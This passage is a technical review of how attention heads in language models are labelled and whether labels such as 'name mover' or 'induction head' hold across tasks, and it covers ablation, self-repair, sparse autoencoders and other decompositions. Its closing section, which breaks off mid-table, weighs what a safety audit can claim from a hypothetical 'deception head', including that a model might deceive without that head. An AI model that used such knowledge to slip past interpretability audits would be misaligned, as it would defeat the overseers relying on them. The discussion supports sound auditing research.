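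In the test with 185 lists of five cities, the head picked out the foreign city 98% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The cosine similarities between a country's query and the cities' keys were −0.47 for its own cities and +0.01 for others, so the head lowers the scores of the cities that belong more than it raises the score of the one that doesn't. If the attention scores were five times these similarities, the foreign city would get 73% of the attention shared among the five.

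This label also explained a puzzling example from ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. They replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places to test whether the mismatch between the two countries mattered.

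| Place named in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

As the label predicts, attention almost disappeared when the place matched the Zambian features. But the typical African country got less than a third as much attention as Ivory Coast, and the label doesn't explain that difference.

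The label also had to become broader to cover this example. In the lists, the head attends from a country to a city that doesn't fit, but here it attends from a country that doesn't fit. "Connects something that fits with something that doesn't" covers both but rules out less. Even the broader label doesn't cover everything the head does in ordinary text.

The 98% result is strong evidence that the head performs this operation, but not that it performs only this one. Every test sentence listed cities, including one that didn't belong, so the test couldn't have revealed another function.

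### Labels that apply in one context

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about what to do when no single description fits a brain area. In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) calls the view that each part of the brain should have exactly one function "absolutism". One version, which is close to the one-function view of attention heads, holds that a part always performs the same computation, even if the information it processes changes. Burnston rejects this version because no single computational model describes everything that one well-studied visual area does, and any description general enough to cover it all would fit almost any brain area.

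Klein proposes attaching each function to a context, meaning the network of brain regions active at the time. If a region has a function in one context, we can infer that it has the same function in a new case that belongs to that context. For the same-set suppression head, a label of this kind would be "in a sentence that lists cities and names a country, attends to the foreign city". It applies to new sentences of that type but not to a travel article.

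The hard part is deciding whether a new case belongs to the context. Klein gives the example of a brain region that responds more to faces than to houses. One group of researchers took this as evidence of a specialised system for faces. Another thought that people recognise both by the same process, but that faces and houses make different demands on the region. The groups disagreed about whether the experiment involved one task or two. Klein suggests checking whether the tasks activate the same network. Interpretability researchers can also check whether the same features determine where a head attends in both cases.

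Some researchers already assign labels by context. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classifies heads by their attention on inputs from the task being studied, because a head's role depends on its inputs. Across different samples of those inputs, 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label, so some labels depended on the sample even within one task.

A label tied to a context is safer, but it can't be used to predict what a head will do elsewhere. Klein thinks general labels are often not very informative either. His example is the pistons in many diesel trucks, which normally pass power from burning fuel to the crankshaft but take power from the wheels to compress air when the driver uses the engine brake. The most general description he can find is that a piston speeds up the truck, slows it down or keeps its speed steady, which is also true of everything else under the hood.

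But that description lists the piston's roles. We can instead describe its operation by saying that it "transfers energy between the gas in a cylinder and the crankshaft", which covers both cases and is false of the radiator. To know whether the truck will speed up, we also need to know what the valves and the fuel system are doing.

The answer selection head may be like the piston, with one operation whose effect depends on what earlier layers have marked. In the line width head, the operation itself seems to change with the type of token, so a description of that head has to include the context. A researcher who has seen it only at line breaks can't infer what it does with years.

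## Whether a label found on one task holds on others

A label that describes a head on one task can be accurate and useful even if the head does something else in other texts. Wang and colleagues set out only to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the IOI sentences about Mary and John, and "name mover" can be the right label for the heads' role in that task.

Their account also led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not alone cause the errors. They concede that someone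 could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

The label can be misleading when a researcher applies it to new inputs. In the sentences with two repeated names, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". A reader could not predict this from their label, in which "S" stands for the subject.

### The IOI circuit on altered sentences

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such sentences. They wrote 200 prompts in which the correct name appears twice before the blank and 200 in which it appears three times. They then compared the whole model with the circuit alone, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages to isolate it. The score is again the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one.

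| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model's score | Circuit's score | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as discarding repeated names and outputting the one that is left. By that description, it should fail when both names are repeated, but it did better than the full model.

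This success came from how researchers isolate a circuit. Only "John" is repeated in the original sentences, so the circuit includes the paths that carry information from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but not the matching paths from other words. Isolating the circuit cuts those other paths, so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is a repeat and suppresses "John" every time. In the whole model, by contrast, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". A circuit can therefore get the right answers on new inputs for a reason that does not apply to the whole model.

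Nainani and colleagues next looked for the circuits the full model uses on the altered sentences. Both circuits contained the original 26 heads, plus 10 or 20 connections that carry information about the repeated "Mary". The circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's score, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original task.

Most of the labels still applied. The name movers still copied names, and no new name movers appeared. The S-inhibition heads needed a broader label. Nainani and colleagues call them "inhibition heads" because they can suppress either repeated name. But that label doesn't predict which name a given head will suppress. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

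The two heads labeled "previous token head", 4.11 and 2.2, also behave differently. Head 4.11 treats the two names alike, while 2.2 gives far more attention to whichever name came first. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and Nainani and colleagues suspect that head 2.2 helps determine which name the later heads suppress, although they have not traced how.

A head can also keep its label while the signals that direct its attention change. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals that make each head attend where it does, one prompt at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the IOI circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Name mover 9.9 copied the right name in both groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in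 a pair, and 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. When the right name came first, 9.9 relied on vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure.

A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. But if Franco and colleagues are right, "name mover" correctly describes what head 9.9 writes in both groups but not how it selects the name. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups by the wording of the sentence instead of the order of the names, so a researcher could not have guessed from one model which change would matter in the other.

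### Circuits for variants of a task

Results from other tasks are mixed. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones or adding a third person to IOI. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. They then checked, for pairs of variants, whether each circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant nearly as well as that variant's own circuit did.

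| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Repeated sequences are the standard test for induction, so the perfect record in the fourth row fits the view that induction is a general operation, though that task had only three variants. In the boxes task, one circuit for identifying the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's score on that question but only 27% of its score when the question was about the eighth object.

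Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no connections in common. People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

The results for subject-verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) are more encouraging. The circuit scored 83% on one template and between 81% and 88% on altered versions, except when an adverb came just before the verb. Small changes of wording also had little effect on the circuits in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text. Rewording the instruction changed those circuits about as much as drawing a new sample of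 examples did.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted shared connections, while the more encouraging study of agreement tested whether one circuit was sufficient on new sentences. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way, so overlap is a weak guide to transfer.

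A circuit can also fail to transfer even though the labels of its heads still hold. In the altered IOI sentences, the heads mostly kept their functions, but the connections between them changed. Studies that compare whole circuits usually do not check each head, so their results cannot distinguish a change in connections from a change in the heads' functions.

A circuit that works across a varied dataset is not evidence that each of its heads does the same thing on every task. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. It reproduced 92% of Llama 3.1's score on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as much as the circuit found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored below zero on boxes, and the boxes circuit reproduced only 12% of the score on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two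 circuits.

### Heads that pick out the sense of a word

Rivière and Trott (2025) tested individual heads more directly in *Start Making Sense(s)*. "Lamb" means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb", so a model has to use the adjective to work out the meaning. They searched two Pythia models for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective, and whose attention grew during training as the model got better at telling the senses apart.

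In the model with 14 million parameters, the strongest candidate was head 2 in layer 3, which gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average. The adjective came immediately before the noun in every test sentence, so a researcher who labelled this a "word-sense head" might have been looking at a previous token head.

Rivière and Trott therefore changed the sentences in two ways. They separated the two words in 310 sentences, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In 360 others, a word from a different part of speech determined the meaning, such as the verb in "He swung the bat" or the noun in "The pond was drained".

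| Change to the sentence | 14M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words between adjective and noun | One of the two main candidates still attended to the adjective | Several heads still attended to the adjective |
| A verb or noun settles the meaning | Almost entirely different heads attended to verbs and to nouns | Some heads attended to the deciding word whatever its part of speech |

The strongest candidate head in the 14M model failed the first test because it attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". In the original sentences it attended to adjectives more than to preceding words in general, so it was not purely a previous token head, but its label would have been badly misleading.

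The heads in the model with 410 million parameters were more robust. Rivière and Trott suggest that a larger model has room for more abstract functions. The smaller model's heads had narrower functions, which contrasts with the idea that heads perform several functions when there are too few of them. However, this comparison covers only two models and only where their heads attend. Rivière and Trott did not test whether the heads help the model understand the altered sentences.

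They did run that test on the original sentences, measuring how closely the distances between a model's representations of a word matched people's judgements of how related its meanings were, then disabling the candidate heads' attention. This worsened the match about 30 times as much in the 14M model as in the 410M model, where the effect disappeared by the last layer. Disabling the heads with the more general behaviour therefore had less effect, perhaps because the larger model has 16 times as many heads and some of them do similar work.

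### Heads that serve several relations in translation

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) is a much broader study. It examines translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian when the right word depends on context. For example, the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. The study covers 50 cases, across four models and several such problems in each language.

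Maka and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a head's function. The first is that the head attends from one kind of word to another, such as from a pronoun to its noun. The second is that the model relies on that attention, so accuracy falls when an experimenter suppresses it. The third is that more of that attention would help, so accuracy rises when an experimenter forces the head to give the second word 99% of its attention. They concentrated on the third.

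One study found "general-purpose" heads, which improved translations when forced to attend to several different relations, across languages and types of problem. In one test of German pronouns, forcing one such head, 18-6 in EuroLLM 1.7B, to attend to the translated noun raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.1%.

Forcing a head's attention shows what the head could contribute, which may differ from what it normally does. It also takes attention away from everything else, which can make the head appear to have several functions. When Maka and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI, head 20-12 improved the score for five relations. The five destinations were the two mentions of the wrong name and the words just before each of the three names, but not the correct name. If the head normally attends to the correct name and suppresses it, moving its attention almost anywhere else would help, and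 a head with one function would seem to serve five relations. Maka and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it may not apply to the translation heads.

The three meanings of "function" can also lead to different conclusions about the same head. When EuroLLM 1.7B is about to write a pronoun, head 14-9 attends strongly to the word just before the English pronoun that the model is translating. Neither strengthening nor weakening this attention had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A label based on the head's attention would be accurate, but would wrongly suggest that the model depends on the head. Maka and colleagues suspect that the model can do without it because of other heads, such as one that attends from the same position to the English pronoun itself.

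### What a drop after ablation means

Ablation can show that a head matters on the inputs tested, but not what the head does. Removing a name mover lowers the IOI score, and so does removing an S-inhibition head, although the first copies a name and the second steers the attention of later heads. Researchers could tell them apart only by examining where each head attends, what it writes and which later components use its output.

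Heads with several functions cause a further problem, because ablating a head removes all of its functions at once. Kadem and Zheng write that the experiment then shows that the head is important but not which function it serves. For example, head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small helps to copy digits and to complete web links. A researcher who ablated it and measured only digit copying would see a clear drop and might call it a digit-copying head, without discovering its role in completing web links.

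Researchers can narrow the intervention by redirecting a head's attention only at positions where it shows a particular behaviour, as in the study of head 1.4. This can separate functions that the head performs at different positions, provided researchers already suspect that those functions exist.

### When ablation shows little or no drop

A small drop is even harder to interpret, because later components may compensate for the missing head. This effect, called self-repair, was first noticed in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they might have missed, and the score fell by only 5%.

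This is partly because other heads began to copy the correct name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The label "backup" therefore describes how the heads respond to the removal, and we can infer little from it about what they do in an intact model.

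McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the repair. They calculated how much its direct effect on the score increased when the name movers were removed, then divided that by the total increase across all later components. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39%. These heads suppress names that earlier heads predict, so they had less to suppress without the name movers. Backup heads accounted for some of the rest.

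| Type of head | When name movers copy "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Lowers its logit less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit |

Researchers still only partly understand what triggers the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' signal that directly predicts the correct name, most backup heads barely responded, so these heads must be reacting to something else in the signal.

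Suppose that a name mover contributes 2.0 to a score of 3.0, and that removing it causes later heads to recover 1.4. With the repair divided roughly as McDougall and colleagues found, the numbers could be:

| Component | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.45 | +0.55 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 1.05 | +0.85 |
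| Everything else | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Ablating the head lowers the score by 0.6. This correctly measures how much worse the model is without the head, but it is less than a third of the 2.0 that the head contributes when present. If the later heads had recovered the full 2.0, ablation would have shown no effect.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. For most layers, ablation changed the answer less than the layer's direct effect would suggest. They had expected it to change the answer more, since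 removing a layer should also disrupt everything that depends on it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the phenomenon is not confined to particular tasks or whole layers. They ablated single heads in several families of models on large samples of ordinary text, and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

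In the example, this is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components recovered more than the head had contributed, so the model did better with the head ablated. Because of this variation, a simple correction, such as multiplying every ablation result by three, would not work.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling and involves no backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the rest of the stream gives the correct token a logit of 15 and rescaling increases it by 2%, the logit rises by 0.3 even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that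 rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair.

Self-repair makes ablation a poor way to test whether a label transfers. If removing a head hurts the model on one task but not on another, the head may be inactive on the second task, or it may have the same function there while the rest of the model compensates more fully for its removal. The tiny effects of removing word-sense heads from the 410M model are ambiguous in this way.

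A researcher can get a clearer answer by running the ablation twice. The first run holds all later components, including the rescaling, at their normal values, and the score in the example falls by the full 2.0. The second run lets later components respond, and the score falls by 0.6. The difference of 1.4 is the size of the repair. This works for name movers because they write directly to the output. An S-inhibition head acts mainly through the name movers, so holding later components fixed would remove most of its effect along with the repair. The researcher would instead have to measure how the head's output changes the name movers' attention.

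## Whether other units describe attention better than heads

A model's behaviour might be a small part of what one attention head does, or it might need several heads at once. In either case, a researcher could describe the layer better by dividing it into units other than heads. Such units are an improvement only if they are easier to describe than heads and together reproduce what the layer does. Ideally, they would also explain why the model attends where it does.

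### Features of a whole layer's output

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small treat all the heads in a layer as one object. The method has four steps:

1. At each token position, take each head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small this is 64 numbers per head.
2. Join the 12 heads' vectors end to end into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers.
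3. Train the SAE to approximate $z$ as a constant plus a few features, $z \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is. Depending on the layer, 3 to 21 features are active at an average position.
4. Cut each direction $d_i$ back into 12 slices, one for each head, and compare their lengths.

The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

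$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If a feature's slice has length 3 for one head, length 1 for another and length 0 for the rest, the first head's share is 75% and the second's is 25%. The survey of all 144 heads was based on these shares. They are only a rough guide, because the output matrix may stretch one head's slice more than another's. They are also fixed, whereas the heads' real contributions to a feature vary from text to text. Kissane and colleagues measured those contributions by splitting the feature's activation on a given text into a sum with one term per head.

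### What the "positional signal" in the IOI circuit is

Researchers used SAEs to answer a question that Wang and colleagues had left open about the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that later heads receive a signal about where the repeated name first appeared, but not how the signal represents that position. It could have represented the name's place in the sentence, for example, or the distance between the two mentions.

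Kissane and colleagues rewrote the output of layer 5 as SAE features plus the reconstruction error, then removed the features one at a time. Removing any one of three features clearly lowered the score. All three were active on repeated names that had earlier come just before or after "and", as in "Mary and John". This suggested that the signal passed to later heads encodes which side of "and" the name was on.

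They tested the idea without SAEs by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. They measured how much of the score remained, with 0% defined as the score when those outputs were set to zero.

| Change to the prompt | Score kept |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text at the start, and more filler between the two mentions | 93% |
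| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43% |

The first result rules out both the name's place in the text and the distance between mentions. The second counts against a general sense of "first name" and "second name", because the order of the names did not change. But 43% is a lot to keep if the signal is "solely determined" by the name's position relative to "and", as the team hypothesised. The experiment therefore shows that "and" is an important cue, but not that it is the only one. "Alongside" also joins two names, so it may produce a weaker version of the same signal.

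Features can add information that head labels leave out. Here they showed that the heads were passing on a fact about a conjunction, whereas the label "induction head" describes only an operation. However, the SAE features did not explain why any head attended where it did, because the SAE receives its input after the attention has happened.

### Old attention patterns and new ones

Two other methods include attention patterns in their units. Jermyn and colleagues developed the multi-token transcoder, in which each feature has three parts. An encoder measures how active the feature is at each source token. A list of numbers, one per head, mixes the layer's existing attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature. A decoder writes the result at the receiving position.

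The mixture can include negative numbers. Suppose head 1 divides its attention between two words, P and Q, and head 2 divides its attention between Q and the first token of the text. A feature with a loading of 2 on head 1 and −2 on head 2 has this pattern:

| Source token | Head 1 | Head 2 | 2 × head 1 − 2 × head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

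If the feature is inactive at the first token, the −1 has no effect, and the information comes only from P, even though neither head attends only to P. Two real heads could do the same if their OV circuits wrote the information along the same direction with opposite signs.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and many of the features had readable patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

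Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, computes new attention patterns instead of mixing the old ones. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at any token. Each small head reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction. It shares a QK circuit the size of an ordinary head's with 63 other small heads, so each layer has 96 QK circuits instead of 12.

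| Method | Source of the attention pattern | Explains why the model attends there? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The model's own, applied beforehand | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the model's own patterns for each feature | No |
| Lorsa | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of units | Only by substituting other circuits of the same size |

Training new QK circuits may not add much. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained with freely trained QK circuits, and 12.4% when He and colleagues copied the original heads' QK weights and kept them fixed. Most of the improvement over ordinary heads therefore seems to come from dividing up the heads' outputs.

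### Attention superposition

The example with P and Q shows how a behaviour could be visible in the sum of several heads but not in any one of them. Researchers call this attention superposition. If it is common, no set of labels for individual heads can be complete.

There is a good deal of indirect evidence for it. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The features also got worse, and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit. About half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Elsewhere in the same paper they put the share of units spread across several heads at about 25%.)

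However, researchers can sometimes find a behaviour by studying one head even when several heads contribute to it. One Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" by induction, and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to it. Both are induction heads, so a researcher who looked at either would find the behaviour. Restricting the feature to one head would still make it less accurate if the two heads respond to slightly different texts.

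Luger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but emerges when a few heads are viewed together. In May 2026 they wrote that they suspected such behaviours exist but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 break lines do not count, because each can be understood by itself. Jermyn and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had been less cautious a year earlier, saying they were more confident in superposition across both heads and layers. The two statements are compatible, since a pattern across thousands of features can be convincing before anyone has worked through a single case.

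Small artificial models do not settle the question either. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an early attempt in which one head made a prediction and a second head cancelled it when the source token was wrong. The researchers doubted that this model showed superposition, because each head had a clear task of its own.

The closest thing to a real case comes from the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, in which several heads share the attention to recent tokens. The heads' OV circuits mostly read different information from those tokens, so the model may use several heads to move more information than one head could. But one of the heads is a recognisable previous token head by itself, so the case fails the stricter standard. Bushnaq and colleagues also prefer to reserve "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than they have heads,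 and they do not claim to have found such a layer. No confirmed case seems to have appeared since.

A behaviour would be harder to find if it depended on weak activity in many heads, each of which does something else when strongly active. Researchers who label each head from the examples that activate it most strongly would miss this behaviour.

### One behaviour or hundreds of features

SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa are all designed so that each unit writes in only one direction. This works well for a behaviour that moves one piece of information, such as "the current sentence is a question", but poorly for copying, because a head that can copy any word needs a different output for each.

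In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for predicting "board" by induction. It is active on the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black". The feature is very precise. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred and the feature was inactive, and "board" was not a sensible prediction in those places. But they found hundreds of similar features, each for predicting a different token. Lorsa similarly has separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and on Italian text.

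Luger and colleagues argue that copying and succession might be better understood as single behaviours that move many dimensions of information at once. They call such a unit a high-rank feature. On this view, the induction head is the better unit, and methods meant to improve on heads have split it into parts. The number of features a method finds in a head is therefore a poor estimate of how many functions the head has.

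Researchers could recombine the pieces by grouping features that use nearly identical mixtures of heads, as induction features often do. But Jermyn and colleagues found their smooth spectrum of behaviours this way, and that spectrum has no obvious point at which to stop merging.

A unit that writes in only one direction can still have more than one job. He et al. found a family of Lorsa units in Llama-3.1-8B that handle arithmetic. For "36+62=", three units help to identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. But the units follow different rules for different operations. One of them responds to addition problems when the second number ends in 2, to subtraction problems when the smaller number ends in 2, and to multiplication problems when the second number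 is 2 or 12. Anyone who labelled that unit from addition alone would miss its other rules, just as people miss a head's other functions when they label it from one task.

### Why the attention side is still hard to read

A head's attention score adds up contributions from pairs of features, one at the receiving position and one at the source:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, \left(q_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, k_n\right),$$

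where $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of features with directions $q_m$ and $k_n$, leaving aside constant terms and reconstruction error. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 terms. Friedman and colleagues add that the features that matter most for what a head writes need not be those that determine where it attends.

In practice, a few terms are often much larger than the rest. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". At least two separate feature matches lead the heads to retrieve "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matches one for "the token after Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The "Mary" feature does not match the aunt-and-uncle feature, so no single pair of directions could describe both matches.

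Attempts to simplify the QK circuit have run into this problem. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features with one query direction and one key direction each, but could not match the real patterns closely with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features, all for induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. In experiments by He and colleagues, Lorsa got much worse if its QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads'. Luger and colleagues hope that most behaviours will need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before, but they accept that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

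Explaining a token's score does not fully explain the attention it receives, either, because its share also depends on the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other tokens mattered. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a growing body of work on why a model attends to a particular token, much of which also breaks weights or activations into simpler pieces.

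*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further to make its attention sparse. In one example, a few heads carry information about a "large" cluster to a position where the opposite is needed, and their OV circuits turn "large" into "small". The heads are still the units, but they are easier to interpret. But the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may have done the task differently.

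### Reconstruction error

SAE features only approximate a layer's output, whereas the heads' outputs add up to it exactly. Kissane and colleagues measured the effect of this error by replacing a layer's output with the SAE's version and comparing the increase in the model's loss with the increase from setting the output to zero. If zeroing the output raises the loss by 0.10 and using the SAE's version raises it by 0.02, the SAE has recovered 80% of the lost performance. In GPT-2 Small, the figure ranged from 76% in layer 8 to 99% in layer 0, and it was 75% for the one layer they tested in Gemma-2B.

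These figures are for one layer at a time. An explanation of a whole model has to cover every layer, and errors accumulate from one layer to the next. Kamath and colleagues tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs for tracing circuits, and found that error terms came to dominate the results. They switched to SAEs on the residual stream and kept the model's own heads as the links between layers.

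The errors may also be systematic. He et al. report that Lorsa and SAEs tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is complete.

### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues divided a layer's weights, instead of its outputs, into parts that each read one direction and write one direction. In one attention layer of their model, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use. Every score in that layer is therefore a sum over at most 720 pairs of parts, plus a small remainder, which makes attention more manageable to analyze.

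One query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with a key part for the word "it". Together they make the model attend from "is" back to "it", mostly through one head and slightly through another. The pair often links "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A label for the whole head would probably have left out both the rule and its errors.

But the parts do not yet reproduce the model well. Keeping only the parts that the method marks as important for each token raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. After a long search, Bushnaq and colleagues also found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the model's predictions, so the method does not yet reliably identify which parts are unimportant.

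Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended the idea to larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, by tying each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. To test how coherent the parts were, they gave a language model four examples that activate a part and one that does not belong, and asked it to find the odd one out. For an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time. For parts made with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it succeeded 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

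Cao and colleagues also rebuilt the IOI circuit from parts of heads. A part of head 3.0 detects the duplicate name, a part of head 5.5 performs induction, and both feed a part of head 8.6 that performs the inhibition. Wang and colleagues had assigned these same functions to the whole heads four years earlier. Because the circuit was already known, the result shows that the method can recover known functions, but not that it would find unknown ones. The method does let researchers say that a part of head 5.5 performs induction without implying anything about the rest of the head.

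### Using heads and features together

None of these methods is ready to replace heads as the standard unit. Lorsa is the closest to everyday use. With Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, anyone can draw circuits for Qwen3-1.7B in which Lorsa units replace the attention layers. But Qwen3-1.7B is only one small model, and each Lorsa unit's attention still comes from a QK circuit that it shares with many others.

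For most purposes, it is currently better to keep heads as the unit and describe their work in terms of features. Kamath and colleagues do this by calculating how much each head contributes to each connection between two features. They name heads for their role in the prompt under study and say they do not expect a head to play only that role elsewhere. Researchers can then use the head to locate where in the model to intervene, and the features to describe what the head is matching and moving there.

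Luger and colleagues suggest testing the replacement methods on a few heads that people already understand. They expect a good method to divide the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 into three units and to keep the answer selection head as one high-rank unit. SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa might divide the line width head correctly, but any method whose units write in only one direction cannot keep the answer selection head as one unit.

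## What a safety audit can claim from a labelled head

A safety audit examines an AI model for dangerous behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. Suppose an auditor learns that one of the model's heads is a "deception head". The head is hypothetical, but the label could mean any of three things about it:

1. The head takes part in deception. On the inputs tested, changing the head changes how often the model deceives.
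2. Deception is the head's main role. It accounts for most of what the head contributes across a broad sample of text.
3. Deception is the head's only role. The head does nothing else that matters.

Most labels have good evidence only for the first claim. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is one of the few heads with good evidence for the second claim, because copy suppression explains 76.9% of its direct effect on predictions. The third claim remains open even for this head.

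All three claims are about one head, and none of them rules out that the model can also deceive without it. Auditors often need to know that too, depending on what they want to conclude:

| Conclusion | What must be true |
|---|---|
| The head is active, so the model is deceiving | The head is almost never active otherwise |
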